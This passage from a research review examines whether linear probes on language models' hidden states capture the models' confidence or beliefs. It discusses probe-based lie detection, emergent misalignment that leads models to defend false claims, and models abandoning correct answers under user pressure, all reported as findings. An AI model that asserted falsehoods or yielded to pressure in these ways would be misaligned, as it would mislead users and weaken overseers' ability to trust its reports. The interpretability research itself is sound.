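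The studies of Gemma started from what the model reports and looked for the internal state behind it. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict a model's accuracy and another to predict its stated confidence, then compared the two probes' directions.

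For the accuracy probe, they sampled 50 answers per question and used the share that were right. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with this share. For the other probe, they asked the model to rate its chance of solving a problem without solving it. This probe explained 85% of the variance in the ratings. The cosine between the two probes' weight vectors was below 0.04 in every layer, so the directions were almost perpendicular.

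Miao and Ungar conclude that models store their likely accuracy and their stated confidence in separate places, and that overconfidence is a failure to report information the model already has. But two probes with perpendicular weights can still read the same variable. If a hidden state stores a value twice, as in the earlier example h = (y, y), probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular but always give the same output.

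Their other analyses address this problem better. They found ten directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted ratings, and looked for the combinations of each that were most strongly correlated. That correlation would be 1 in the example, but was at most 0.40 in Qwen. One set of directions also explained at most 5.6% of the variance in what the other set predicted. So the two probes seem to read largely different things.

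The separation between stated confidence and accuracy isn't complete. Miao and Ungar also compared average hidden states instead of probe weights, and found a cosine of up to 0.26 between the direction from low to high ratings and the direction from low to high accuracy. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional hidden states would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the alignment is weak but probably real.

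When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell to −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this *reasoning contamination* because they think the work of solving a problem distorts the model's assessment of its chances. However, the prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of its solution. The change must therefore come from the wording of the request or from preparation for the task.

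### Steering what the model reports

Miao and Ungar also changed the ratings by steering. On maths problems, the strongest steering in each direction moved Mistral's average rating from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%, and Llama's from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. A vector made from maths problems worked on other subjects, though it had little effect on Qwen, whose average rating on trivia ranged only from 53% to 64%.

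These vectors probably have little to do with the model's own assessment. To make them, the researchers added notes to the prompt, such as an instruction to be very cautious or to trust its reasoning, and compared high and low ratings of the same question. Comparing ratings of the same question controls for difficulty, but it also removes most of what would make a model more confident about one question than another, so the vectors mainly reflect the response to the notes. The added vectors were also large, up to three-quarters of the hidden state's usual length.

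The researchers then used the accuracy probe to choose a steering strength for each question, so that the model's rating would match the probe's prediction. On maths, the average gap between ratings and accuracy fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama and from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral. This is useful, but the probe was trained on answers marked right or wrong, and steering made the model state the probe's prediction. Printing that prediction next to the answer would have given the user the same information. The result therefore isn't evidence that the models had good estimates of their accuracy and failed to report them.

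### Hedging

People also express confidence without numbers, as in "I'm not sure, but maybe Bournemouth". In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to score how uncertain other models' answers sounded. They then took the average hidden state for the questions that drew the most uncertain answers and subtracted the average for those that drew the least uncertain ones. Adding the resulting vector made three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. A vector from one set of questions also worked on two others.

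Hedging was only loosely related to semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on a set of web-search questions and 0.05 on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. Refusals partly explain these weak correlations. A model that says "I don't know" every time sounds very uncertain but has a semantic entropy near 0, and Llama refused 43% of the PopQA questions. So the near-zero correlation on PopQA isn't good evidence that Llama's hedging is unrelated to its uncertainty.

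Ji and colleagues used the vector to make a model hedge more when its answers varied but its wording sounded sure. Averaged over four models, the share of responses that were wrong and sounded confident fell by about 30%. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 32.4% to 22.3%, while refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9% and right answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. Of the 10.1-point drop in confident errors, 6.7 points came from the model giving fewer wrong answers, mostly because it refused more often, and only 3.4 came from hedging wrong answers.

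On TriviaQA, a random vector cut Llama's confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, almost as much as the hedging vector, which cut them to 19.0%. The hedging vector did much better than the random one on the other two sets. On the web-search questions, for example, the rate was 26.2% with the hedging vector and 35.2% with the random one. The hedging vector therefore has a specific effect on how sure the model sounds, but most of the improvement on TriviaQA could come from disturbing answers that the researchers' detector had already flagged as doubtful.

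### Why the results differ, and which state is the better candidate

The Gemma results are compatible with Miao and Ungar's because the two groups measured different things at different times. Miao and Ungar asked for ratings before the model had an answer, so the ratings could reflect only how well it expected to do. The state after Gemma's answer concerns that particular answer. Timing can make a large difference. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, the AUROC of stated confidence on maths rose from 0.61 before solving to 0.77 afterwards for two proprietary models, but only from 0.59 to 0.62 for open ones.

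Timing can't be the whole explanation, because Kumaran also found that the directions for correctness and for the decision to abstain were nearly perpendicular in a state recorded after the answer. The training labels also matter, because the model's ratings aren't accurate enough for a probe trained on them to find the same variable as a probe trained on correctness.

The state behind the ratings is a better candidate for a credence than the accuracy direction. It concerns a specific answer, and altering it changes both the model's rating of that answer and whether the model accepts it. States recorded at the same point also predict whether the model will abstain. The accuracy direction predicts success well, but in other studies, steering along the probe's direction has had little effect on behaviour.

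Reasoning models give further evidence that the state behind the ratings affects more than ratings. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three 32-billion-parameter models. The models usually propose one answer, then check and repeat it several times before they stop. The researchers asked for a rating after each proposal and took the difference between the average states for high and low ratings.

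They then steered along this direction when the model had not been asked for a rating. In Olmo 3 32B, steering towards low confidence raised the probability that the next token would be a word such as "Wait" by 0.36, and steering towards high confidence lowered it by 0.22. A second direction, built from the model's decisions to continue or stop, was about as effective. But it moved ratings by only 0.6 to 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 for the first direction.

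Continuously steering the models towards high confidence, starting at a proposal partway through their reasoning, shortened the reasoning by an average of 1,323 tokens and about four proposals. Steering towards low confidence added about 2,500 tokens and nearly five proposals. Accuracy changed little, as we would expect if the models were mostly rechecking answers they had already settled on.

We would expect a credence to affect both a model's confidence ratings and whether it checks an answer. But "Wait" and "Hmm" express doubt, so a vector that only changed how sure the model sounds would also make those words more or less likely. A model that has written "Wait" will usually go on to check something, so the word alone could cause the longer reasoning.

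The same worry applies to any direction taken from ratings. Miao and Ungar's vectors show that instructions about tone can change a rating, presumably without changing how well the answer fits the question. A better test would swap the model's internal states after two answers and check whether the rating, the yes-or-no verdict and the decision to abstain all change together, since a change in tone should affect the rating much more than the other two.

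### Why a rating can come from an internal state and still be wrong

Suppose the state after an answer represents a confidence of 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, and the model reports these as 90%, 95% and 99%. The state determines the rating, and the rating rises with the represented confidence, but the model greatly overstates its confidence. If it reported all three as 95%, the rating would convey nothing about the state. Some models come close to this. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when someone simply asks for a percentage.

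A rating can also leave out information that the model has computed. In Gemma, the state after a wrong answer predicted the later verdict much better than the rating did. Goel and colleagues found a more extreme case in their arithmetic problems. Probes detected planted errors almost perfectly, but the models' stated confidence seemed to depend on whether the final answer looked plausible, not on whether the steps leading to it were sound.

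A model can report the state perfectly and still be wrong about the world. If it has a confidence of 0.95 in the wrong answer "Sydney" and says "95%", the mistake is in its evaluation of the answer, and asking for the rating differently wouldn't fix it. This matters in practice because the ratings in Kumaran's study predicted whether models would stand by their answers better than they predicted whether those answers were right.

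## Does decoded confidence respond to evidence as a credence would?

A credence should change when an agent learns something relevant, and Bayes' rule determines by how much. Researchers can therefore give a model new evidence and compare the change in decoded confidence with the change Bayes' rule prescribes.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.60 that a shop is open, so its odds are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. It then sees that the lights are on, which is four times as likely if the shop is open as if it is closed. This evidence multiplies the odds by 4, giving odds of 6 and a credence of 6/7, or 0.857. Then a customer walks out with a full bag. If this is also four times as likely when the shop is open, whether or not the lights are on, the odds rise to 24 and the credence to 0.96.

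The two pieces of evidence are equally strong, but the first raised the credence by 0.26 and the second by only 0.10. The shifts are equal on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses this form of Bayes' rule to model how language models respond to examples in a prompt:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio.

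The likelihood ratio here is 4, so each piece of evidence adds 1.39.

| | Credence | Odds | Log-odds | Output of a probe that halves the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Lights on | 0.857 | 6 | 1.79 | 0.71 |
| Customer leaves | 0.96 | 24 | 3.18 | 0.83 |

A linear probe's total before the sigmoid, w·h + b, is a log-odds too. But its scale depends on the probe's training questions and labels, so researchers can't require it to rise by exactly 1.39. The probe in the last column understates every credence, but its total rises by the same amount, 0.69, each time. Researchers can instead test whether equally strong evidence shifts the total equally, whether irrelevant text leaves it unchanged, and whether the order of the evidence makes no difference.

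A probe could fail these tests because the model itself updates badly. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with various passages and asked for their confidence. Helpful passages raised it. Passages taken from other questions lowered it in five of six combinations of model and question set, although they should have left it unchanged. For GPT-4o on science questions, it fell from 0.925 to 0.861. If a probe read this confidence perfectly, its output would fall too. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence against the probe if another measure of the model's confidence passes it.

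### Premises that should and shouldn't matter

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how truth probes respond to a premise placed before a statement. One set of prompts uses descriptions of pictures. For example, the premise might be that a picture shows four children playing in some water, and the statement that the children are wet. The other set uses school science questions, such as whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. Each prompt labels its premise as correct or incorrect.

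The *premise effect* is the change that an affirmed premise makes:

PE = (probe's output after the premise) − (probe's output without it).

Suppose a probe gives "The children are wet" a score of 0.50 without the premise and 0.80 with it, so that PE is 0.30. Schouten and colleagues define four consistency errors and express each as a multiple of PE. The outputs in this table are invented to show how the errors work:

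| Error | Change to the premise | Ideal output | Actual output | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Random characters replace its text | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50 |
| E2 | An unrelated premise replaces it | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 |
| E3 | The prompt calls it incorrect | 0.50 or less | 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33 |
| E4 | The prompt calls it incorrect | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 |

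E3 and E4 are based on opposite assumptions about the same change. For E3, the assumption is that the model believes the prompt, so a premise labelled incorrect should no longer support the statement. For E4, it is that the model ignores the label and relies on its own view of the premise. Any probe that responds to premises will show at least one of these errors, and a credence could reasonably show some of both, depending on how much the model trusts the prompt.

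The researchers trained some probes on statements without premises and then tested them with premises present. On the science questions, the output of one such probe on Llama2-7B averaged 0.78 when the premises supported the statement and 0.24 when they contradicted it. The probe's output therefore moved in the right direction even though it wasn't trained on examples of evidence.

It failed the irrelevance test. Its E1 was 1.04 and its E2 was 0.90, so random characters and unrelated premises moved its output about as much as real premises did. A similar probe trained with premises present had lower errors, 0.52 and 0.58. The errors ignore the direction of the change, so they don't show whether random characters push the output towards "true". They also become large when the real premise has little effect.

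E2 is a questionable test for the pictures because the prompt presents the unrelated premises as descriptions of the same picture, when they actually describe other pictures. If someone tells you that a picture shows two men playing chess, you have good reason to doubt that it shows wet children. This problem doesn't arise with the science questions, or with random characters in either set.

Schouten and colleagues also compared OLMo-7B, an open model, with a version trained to follow instructions. The later layers of the instruction-trained version depended more on whether the prompt labeled a premise correct. Such training may make a model more likely to represent a prompt's claims as true, even when they conflict with its own assessment.

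To test causation, they moved the hidden states of affirmed premises in Llama2-13B towards "false" along the probe's direction, then applied the same probe to the statement that followed. Scores fell for statements that the premises supported and rose for statements that they contradicted. The largest change was about ten percentage points. We would expect this if the model uses a premise's truth value to assess later statements. But the experiment measured only the probe's scores, so it doesn't show that the model's answers would have changed.

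### Conversations that invert a truth probe

A longer conversation can reverse a truth probe's output. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions and recorded its hidden state at the answer token, once for "Yes" and once for "No". They trained a probe to separate factual answers from false ones and summarised its performance with a margin:

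margin = sum over questions of (total for the factual answer − total for the false answer).

A negative margin means that the probe tends to score false answers above factual ones.

In their first experiment, the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and to reverse its answers. After a few examples, the margin became negative. The probe had apparently learned to detect which answer the prompt called for, which in ordinary prompts is the factual one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, so that the probe had to separate facts from falsehoods in both kinds of prompt.

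They then replayed scripted conversations as though Gemma had written the assistant's side. In one, the assistant discussed its own consciousness, and in another it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences). A conversation that Gemma had actually taken part in had a similar effect.

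Gemma's answers changed too. Its accuracy fell only from 99% to 95% on general questions, but from 86% to 36% on questions about consciousness and from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras. (The researchers counted denying consciousness as the factual answer.) So this probe's output changed along with the model's answers, and didn't reflect a stable assessment that the model had stopped expressing.

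The most revealing script is an argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious. The margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. If an agent has heard both sides, its credence should reflect all the arguments so far and shouldn't depend so heavily on whose turn it is to speak.

Framing also mattered. The margin hardly changed after the model wrote a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and a story about a conscious language model changed it less than the conversations did. The margin moved part of the way back after a final exchange in which the assistant criticised its earlier claims about chakras. Lampinen and colleagues think that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, and they warn against assuming that a direction keeps the same meaning throughout a conversation. They tested only a few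 conversations.

### Playing Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether adopting a role is enough to invert a truth probe. If it is, a model playing Charles Darwin should represent Victorian mistakes as true. They used ten historical figures and five typical characters from past eras. For each, they wrote false statements the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

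A prompt made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time but hardly changed the truth probe's scores for the character's beliefs. The researchers also tried stronger methods. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. Open Character Training used in-character answers and self-descriptions to teach it a written account of the character's outlook. For comparison, they studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many other ways.

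They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also had the model assert a false claim, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded how often it defended the claim.

| Method | Rise in score of false statements | False claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

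The last row isn't directly comparable to the others because its rise of 0.28 is for different statements, which deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible.

After persona fine-tuning, the model defended 65% of the character's true beliefs but only 14% of the false ones, and it often withdrew a false claim while staying in character. So it still distinguished truth from falsehood while playing a character who would not have. The probe's scores for individual statements also predicted which claims the persona models would defend. They defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above. This relationship is weak, but it connects the probe's score to the model's behaviour. The relationship is weaker across training methods, since Open Character Training raised scores less than half as much as emergent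 misalignment did but led to slightly more defence of claims.

### Has the model changed its mind?

When a conversation or further training changes a truth probe's output, the model's belief may have changed. The probe may instead be tracking what is assumed true in the conversation, or it may no longer fit the model's hidden states.

A changed belief should affect more than the next answer: the model should also defend it when challenged and use it in other reasoning. Emergent misalignment fits this pattern best, because the models also reasoned from their false claims 82% of the time when a later question depended on them. Persona fine-tuning fits it poorly. A changed belief is also unlikely to explain the scripted argument about consciousness, because the belief would have to change with every turn.

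Tracking the conversation would help a system predict text. A reader of a story needs to know that a chest is empty once someone has taken the key out of it, even though the chest doesn't exist. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used this kind of example when it trained probes to recover which propositions hold in the situation a text describes. If Gemma also represents what the current speaker has claimed, the probe's output should reverse on topics where the assistant has made false claims and stay the same on general science, as Lampinen and colleagues found.

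This explanation also helps reconcile the two role-play studies. In the chakras script, the assistant asserted false claims about the topics of the later questions. A prompt that describes Darwin gives the model a role but doesn't normally assert that the aether exists. Playing a role may therefore matter less than the claims already made in the conversation. But the studies used different models and kinds of statements, so only an experiment that varied the role and the claims separately could settle this.

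A probe may no longer fit a model after fine-tuning. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained new probes on the fine-tuned versions of Llama, the new directions had an average cosine of 0.40 with the original direction after Open Character Training and about 0.58 after emergent misalignment. The choice of probe can change the conclusion. After Open Character Training, the new probes gave lower scores to modern truths that the character would have rejected, but the original probe did not. The models' behaviour was consistent with the new probes' scores, since the models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before. For emergent misalignment, both kinds of probe showed the rise in false statements.

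Poor fit is a less convincing explanation for the results from the conversations. The weights didn't change, and the probe still worked on general questions in the same context. It was also consistently wrong about the conversation's topic, whereas a probe that had merely stopped working should score near chance. But Lampinen and colleagues found signs that a direction's function can change. Steering along a related direction, taken from the token before the answer, made Gemma more likely to say "Yes" to questions about chakras in an empty context but more likely to say "No" after the chakras conversation.

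The best explanation for Gemma's reversals therefore seems to be that the probe tracks the conversation, while changed belief is more plausible for emergent misalignment. If the probe does track the conversation, its output could still be a kind of confidence. But it would be confidence in a different proposition, such as "according to this assistant, it experiences qualia", so it would be a mistake to read it as a credence about the world.

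### Asking the same question again

Truth probes score a fixed statement, whereas correctness probes score the model's own answer, which can change after a user replies. Tran's probe, which gave higher scores to wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B repeated, used the hidden state averaged over the answer tokens. Tran trained it on the first answers to 200 trivia questions and did not retrain it after the user sent another message. Tran compared it with stated confidence, P(True) and the answer's likelihood (the exponentiated average log-probability of its tokens).

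| User's message | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Says the answer is correct | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

The table shows average changes over all 200 questions. On the 81 wrong answers that stayed wrong after the user simply asked again, the probe's output rose by 0.38, while P(True) rose by only 0.01. Tran is right that measures which respond so differently can't all be estimates of a single confidence, but one of them could still be a good estimate.

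Some of the 0.38 rise could be an artifact of testing the probe on its training questions. The probe had perfectly separated the correct first answers from the wrong ones, so it had given the wrong ones very low scores. A later answer to the same question has a somewhat different hidden state, which can change the score, and any sizable change from a score near zero must be an increase.

Tran therefore trained new probes and tested them only on held-out questions. The rise was still 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B, and none of the probes trained on shuffled labels matched it. For Llama-3-8B, the rise was 0.20. The effect did not replicate in four other models. In Qwen2-7B the rise was 0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero, and in Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 the probe's output fell. So we can't treat the result as a general property of correctness probes.

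### Which changes could a credence explain?

When the user gave the right answer and Qwen2.5-7B switched to it, the probe's output rose by 0.64. A credence could explain this. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.60 that Sydney is the capital of Australia, 0.30 that it is Canberra and 0.10 that it is some other city. A user then says "Canberra", and the user is four times as likely to say this if Canberra is the capital as if it is not.

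| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Canberra | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Another city | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| The model's current answer | 0.60 (Sydney) | 0.63 (Canberra) |

The credence in Sydney has nearly halved and the credence in Canberra has more than doubled, but a perfect probe of confidence in the current answer would rise only from 0.60 to 0.63. A researcher who watched only this number would miss most of the update. If the user were more trustworthy, the number would rise much further. The probe's output also fell by 0.35 when a user persuaded the model to abandon a right answer. That drop could also reflect a credence, if the model was less sure of its new answer than of the old one.

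The rise after simple re-asking is harder to explain. The user supplied no evidence about the answer, and a model's repetition of its own answer isn't independent evidence for it. The rise also didn't depend on a change in the answer. It was 0.40 for the 67 wrong answers that the model repeated exactly and 0.32 for the 14 that it reworded or replaced with another wrong answer.

If we take the probe's scale at face value, a rise of 0.38 is a large update. Raising the credence in a single answer by that much requires a likelihood ratio of at least about 5, the minimum being for a move from 0.31 to 0.69. That is stronger evidence than the lights in the shop window. The scale is arbitrary, so we shouldn't rely much on this figure, but any consistent rise is a problem when the correct shift is zero.

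Comparing the effect of a user's agreement with that of a repeated question doesn't depend on the scale. Agreement, such as "Yes, that's correct", is at least a little evidence for the answer, while asking again is none. On unseen questions, the probe's output for answers that stayed wrong rose by 0.32 in both cases. A credence should have risen more after agreement if the model gave the user's opinion any weight, and should not have risen in either case if it gave none.

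A simpler explanation than rising credence is that the frozen probe responds to something about an answer that already appears in the conversation. A defender of the credence reading could say that Qwen2.5-7B irrationally becomes surer of an answer by repeating it, as people sometimes do, but the model's other behaviour doesn't support this. Its stated confidence fell, P(True) hardly changed, and it usually abstained on these questions when it could. Tran calls the probe's output a measure of persistence and makes no claim about belief, or about whether the signal causes the model to keep its answer.

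P(True) came closer to the standard on these questions. It barely changed when the user only asked again, and it fell by 0.85 when the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. After the user argued for a wrong answer, P(True) still ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.86, while the AUROC of a probe tested on unseen questions fell from 0.85 to 0.65.

### Evidence with a known correct response

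In most of these experiments, nobody can say exactly how far a credence should have moved. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the evidence from a process whose probabilities they know. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, show a model the flips of a biased coin one at a time. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads on the next flip is

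(1 + number of heads) / (2 + number of flips).

Starting from a uniform prior over a coin's bias, a Bayesian who sees seven heads in ten flips should assign a probability of 8/12, or 0.67, to heads on the next flip. BayesBench takes the model's estimate from its output probabilities, but the same design could test a probe on hidden states.

Testing how a probe's output changes with new evidence would also reveal differences that can't be seen in a single decoded number. After one head in two flips, the correct estimate of the coin's chance of heads is 0.5, and another head raises it to 0.6. After 50 heads in 100 flips, the estimate is also 0.5, but another head raises it only to 0.505. Someone who completely trusted a statement that the coin was fair would stay at 0.5. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) derives Bayesian standards for cases like these, to separate the content of a model's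 belief from the weight of evidence behind it. A probe that outputs 0.5 in all three cases may be correct, but only its response to the next flip would show whether it tracks a state that updates properly.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) applied a design with known posteriors to probes in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. In their task, a user chooses one of three flights in each of five rounds, and the model must infer how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and number of stops. An ideal Bayesian assistant provides the correct beliefs after every choice. The researchers trained linear probes to recover those beliefs from the hidden states of an unmodified Gemma-2 9B, a version fine-tuned on the ideal assistant's recommendations, and a version fine-tuned on the user's true choices.

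The gap between decoded and correct beliefs is measured here by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. Before the final choice, the smallest gap was 0.25 for the version trained on the ideal assistant and 0.40 for the version trained on the user's choices. After it, the gaps were 0.35 and 0.45. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version's decoded beliefs, so both passed the order test. Their decoded beliefs also responded appropriately when some of the user's choices were random. Probes on the unmodified model recovered none of this. All three versions received the same text, so the fine-tuned models must have computed something that a linear probe couldn't derive directly from the user's choices.

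The link to behaviour was weaker. A closer match between decoded and correct beliefs did not predict choices closer to the ideal ones. But transferring hidden states from the version trained on the ideal assistant to the other version improved its recommendations, so these states affected what the model recommended.

A language model may represent correct posteriors in simpler settings without fine-tuning. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave unmodified models long sequences of symbols from a hidden Markov model, which moves between unseen states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. Linear probes recovered the correct probabilities of the unseen states better than they recovered shuffled or random ones.

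The study also checked whether the probes found more than the model's prediction of the next symbol. This check can't work for one of the processes, because its unseen-state probabilities and next-symbol probabilities are linearly equivalent, so no linear probe can tell them apart.

These results show that hidden states can encode probabilities that change correctly with the evidence. But both studies trained their probes on the correct posteriors, whereas a correctness probe is trained on answers marked right or wrong. A correctness probe may miss such probabilities even where the model has them, as the frozen probe on Qwen2.5-7B seems to have missed whatever kept P(True) steady.

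## When would a decoded number count as the model's credence?

Experiments can show that a decoded number predicts accuracy, affects behaviour or responds to evidence, but not which of these are required for it to count as a credence, because that depends on what a credence is. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes a standard for beliefs that also covers degrees of belief.

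We can learn about people's credences by offering them bets. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows thinks rain is more likely. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it's unclear whether it would care about money, but researchers can read and change every number inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth that marks a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and that the model uses to produce its output.

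### Four criteria

On their account, a representation is more belief-like the better it does on four criteria:

- *Accuracy*: what the probe decodes is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. For credences, this means a good score under a proper scoring rule.
- *Coherence*: the decoded beliefs fit together. The credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same credence as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The method also works on combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
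- *Uniformity*: the same representation, decoded in the same way, works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- *Use*: the model uses the representation in the way that is appropriate for a belief.

Accuracy is not enough to show that a decoded number is the model's credence, because researchers can label only settled facts, and on settled facts truth coincides with other properties, such as being accepted by scientists or easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since a model trained on false text might reasonably believe falsehoods. They rejected this because reasonableness is hard to test and true beliefs better explain why models succeed. They also require accuracy only where the model should have true beliefs, so a probe doesn't have to give a low score to the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital when the model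 is sure of it.

Researchers can test coherence without knowing any answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model's credences in the two possibilities should add up to 1. But another person's opinions can be coherent too. A model that predicts text may well represent what a typical encyclopedia editor believes, and a probe that decoded those opinions could pass every test of coherence.

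Uniformity isn't sufficient either, because a representation of sentence length could be perfectly uniform. It is also the criterion most open to revision, because its purpose is partly practical, to let researchers read a model's beliefs on questions they can't answer themselves. If a model tracked the truth in a different way for each subject, Herrmann and Levinstein would still say it has beliefs in some sense, but not that it has a single representation of them.

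To count as a belief, a representation must affect the model's behaviour in the right way. Some representations affect behaviour without being beliefs. For example, if researchers changed the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" as the next word instead of "are". In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples of belief, someone going out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should recommend the newspaper. This prediction assumes the model's goal is to help, since the same belief would lead to different advice if the goal were to get the person wet.

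All four criteria concern a model at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether its beliefs must also change properly over time, partly because philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires this even of people. So a probe could meet their standard even if its readings changed in the wrong way when the model received new evidence.

### Linear probes and the four criteria

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested linear probes against all four criteria. They trained controlled probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads of decoder-only models.

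The large models did well on accuracy, because the probes were strongly sensitive to whether statements were true. They also did well on use, since steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was only moderate, as measured with calibrated probes and by testing probes on datasets they were not trained on. On uniformity, training on diverse data gave truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results for single heads were especially encouraging, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have attitudes such as belief on some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, a version of the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role.

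This is the most direct evidence so far that some probes find belief-like states, but two of the results are weaker than they seem. A probe trained on diverse data can find whatever works across those subjects, so a direction learned from one subject that works on all the others would be better evidence of uniformity. A reliable change in behaviour meets the use criterion only if a different belief would produce the same change. The criteria were also applied to truth rather than confidence, and a direction that separates true statements from false ones doesn't necessarily represent how confident the model is in each.

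### The earlier case against probes

Levinstein and Herrmann, who proposed the criteria, had earlier argued that probes were failing to find beliefs at all. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), they rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes on LLaMA 30B, which has 60 layers, and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The table shows the range of accuracy across three layers.

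| Subject | Original sentences | Negated sentences, with no negations in training | Negated sentences, with some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would score each negated sentence like the original and be right on only about 18% of the negated facts. The actual probes did better than that but usually worse than guessing. The results in the last column are more damaging, because those probes were trained on the original version of every test sentence and on hundreds of negated sentences about the other subject. If they had found the model's representation of truth, they should have done much better.

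Levinstein and Herrmann also tested Contrast-Consistent Search, which trains a probe on claims and their negations without labels. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one, so it had mostly learned to detect "not". Burns and colleagues had adjusted the hidden states to hide this cue, but the same adjustment didn't work here.

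Later work has largely answered the objection about negation. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier by Bürger and colleagues that separated true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B. They found that the middle layers of small models were the most informative, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann read only layers 52, 56 and 60 of 60. That choice of layers and the shortage of negated sentences in the training data may explain some of the failure.

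Their other objection, that a probe might detect some property other than truth, is harder to answer. Their examples include "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "believed by person X". Adding negated sentences rules out some of these but not all, because researchers still need statements whose truth is beyond dispute. The 94% also comes from unambiguous statements. To separate truth from common belief, researchers would need many true statements that most people reject, and the model may be wrong about those too. Gemma's reversals during scripted conversations suggest that the worry about other properties is realistic.

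### Could a confidence state be wrong about the model's chances?

A probe's probabilities may be accurate without being the model's credences. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by listening to an uncle who is always wrong. When the uncle expects a price to rise, the forecaster predicts a fall. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's opinions, but they aren't what he believes, because he buys shares according to his own opinions rather than the forecasts.

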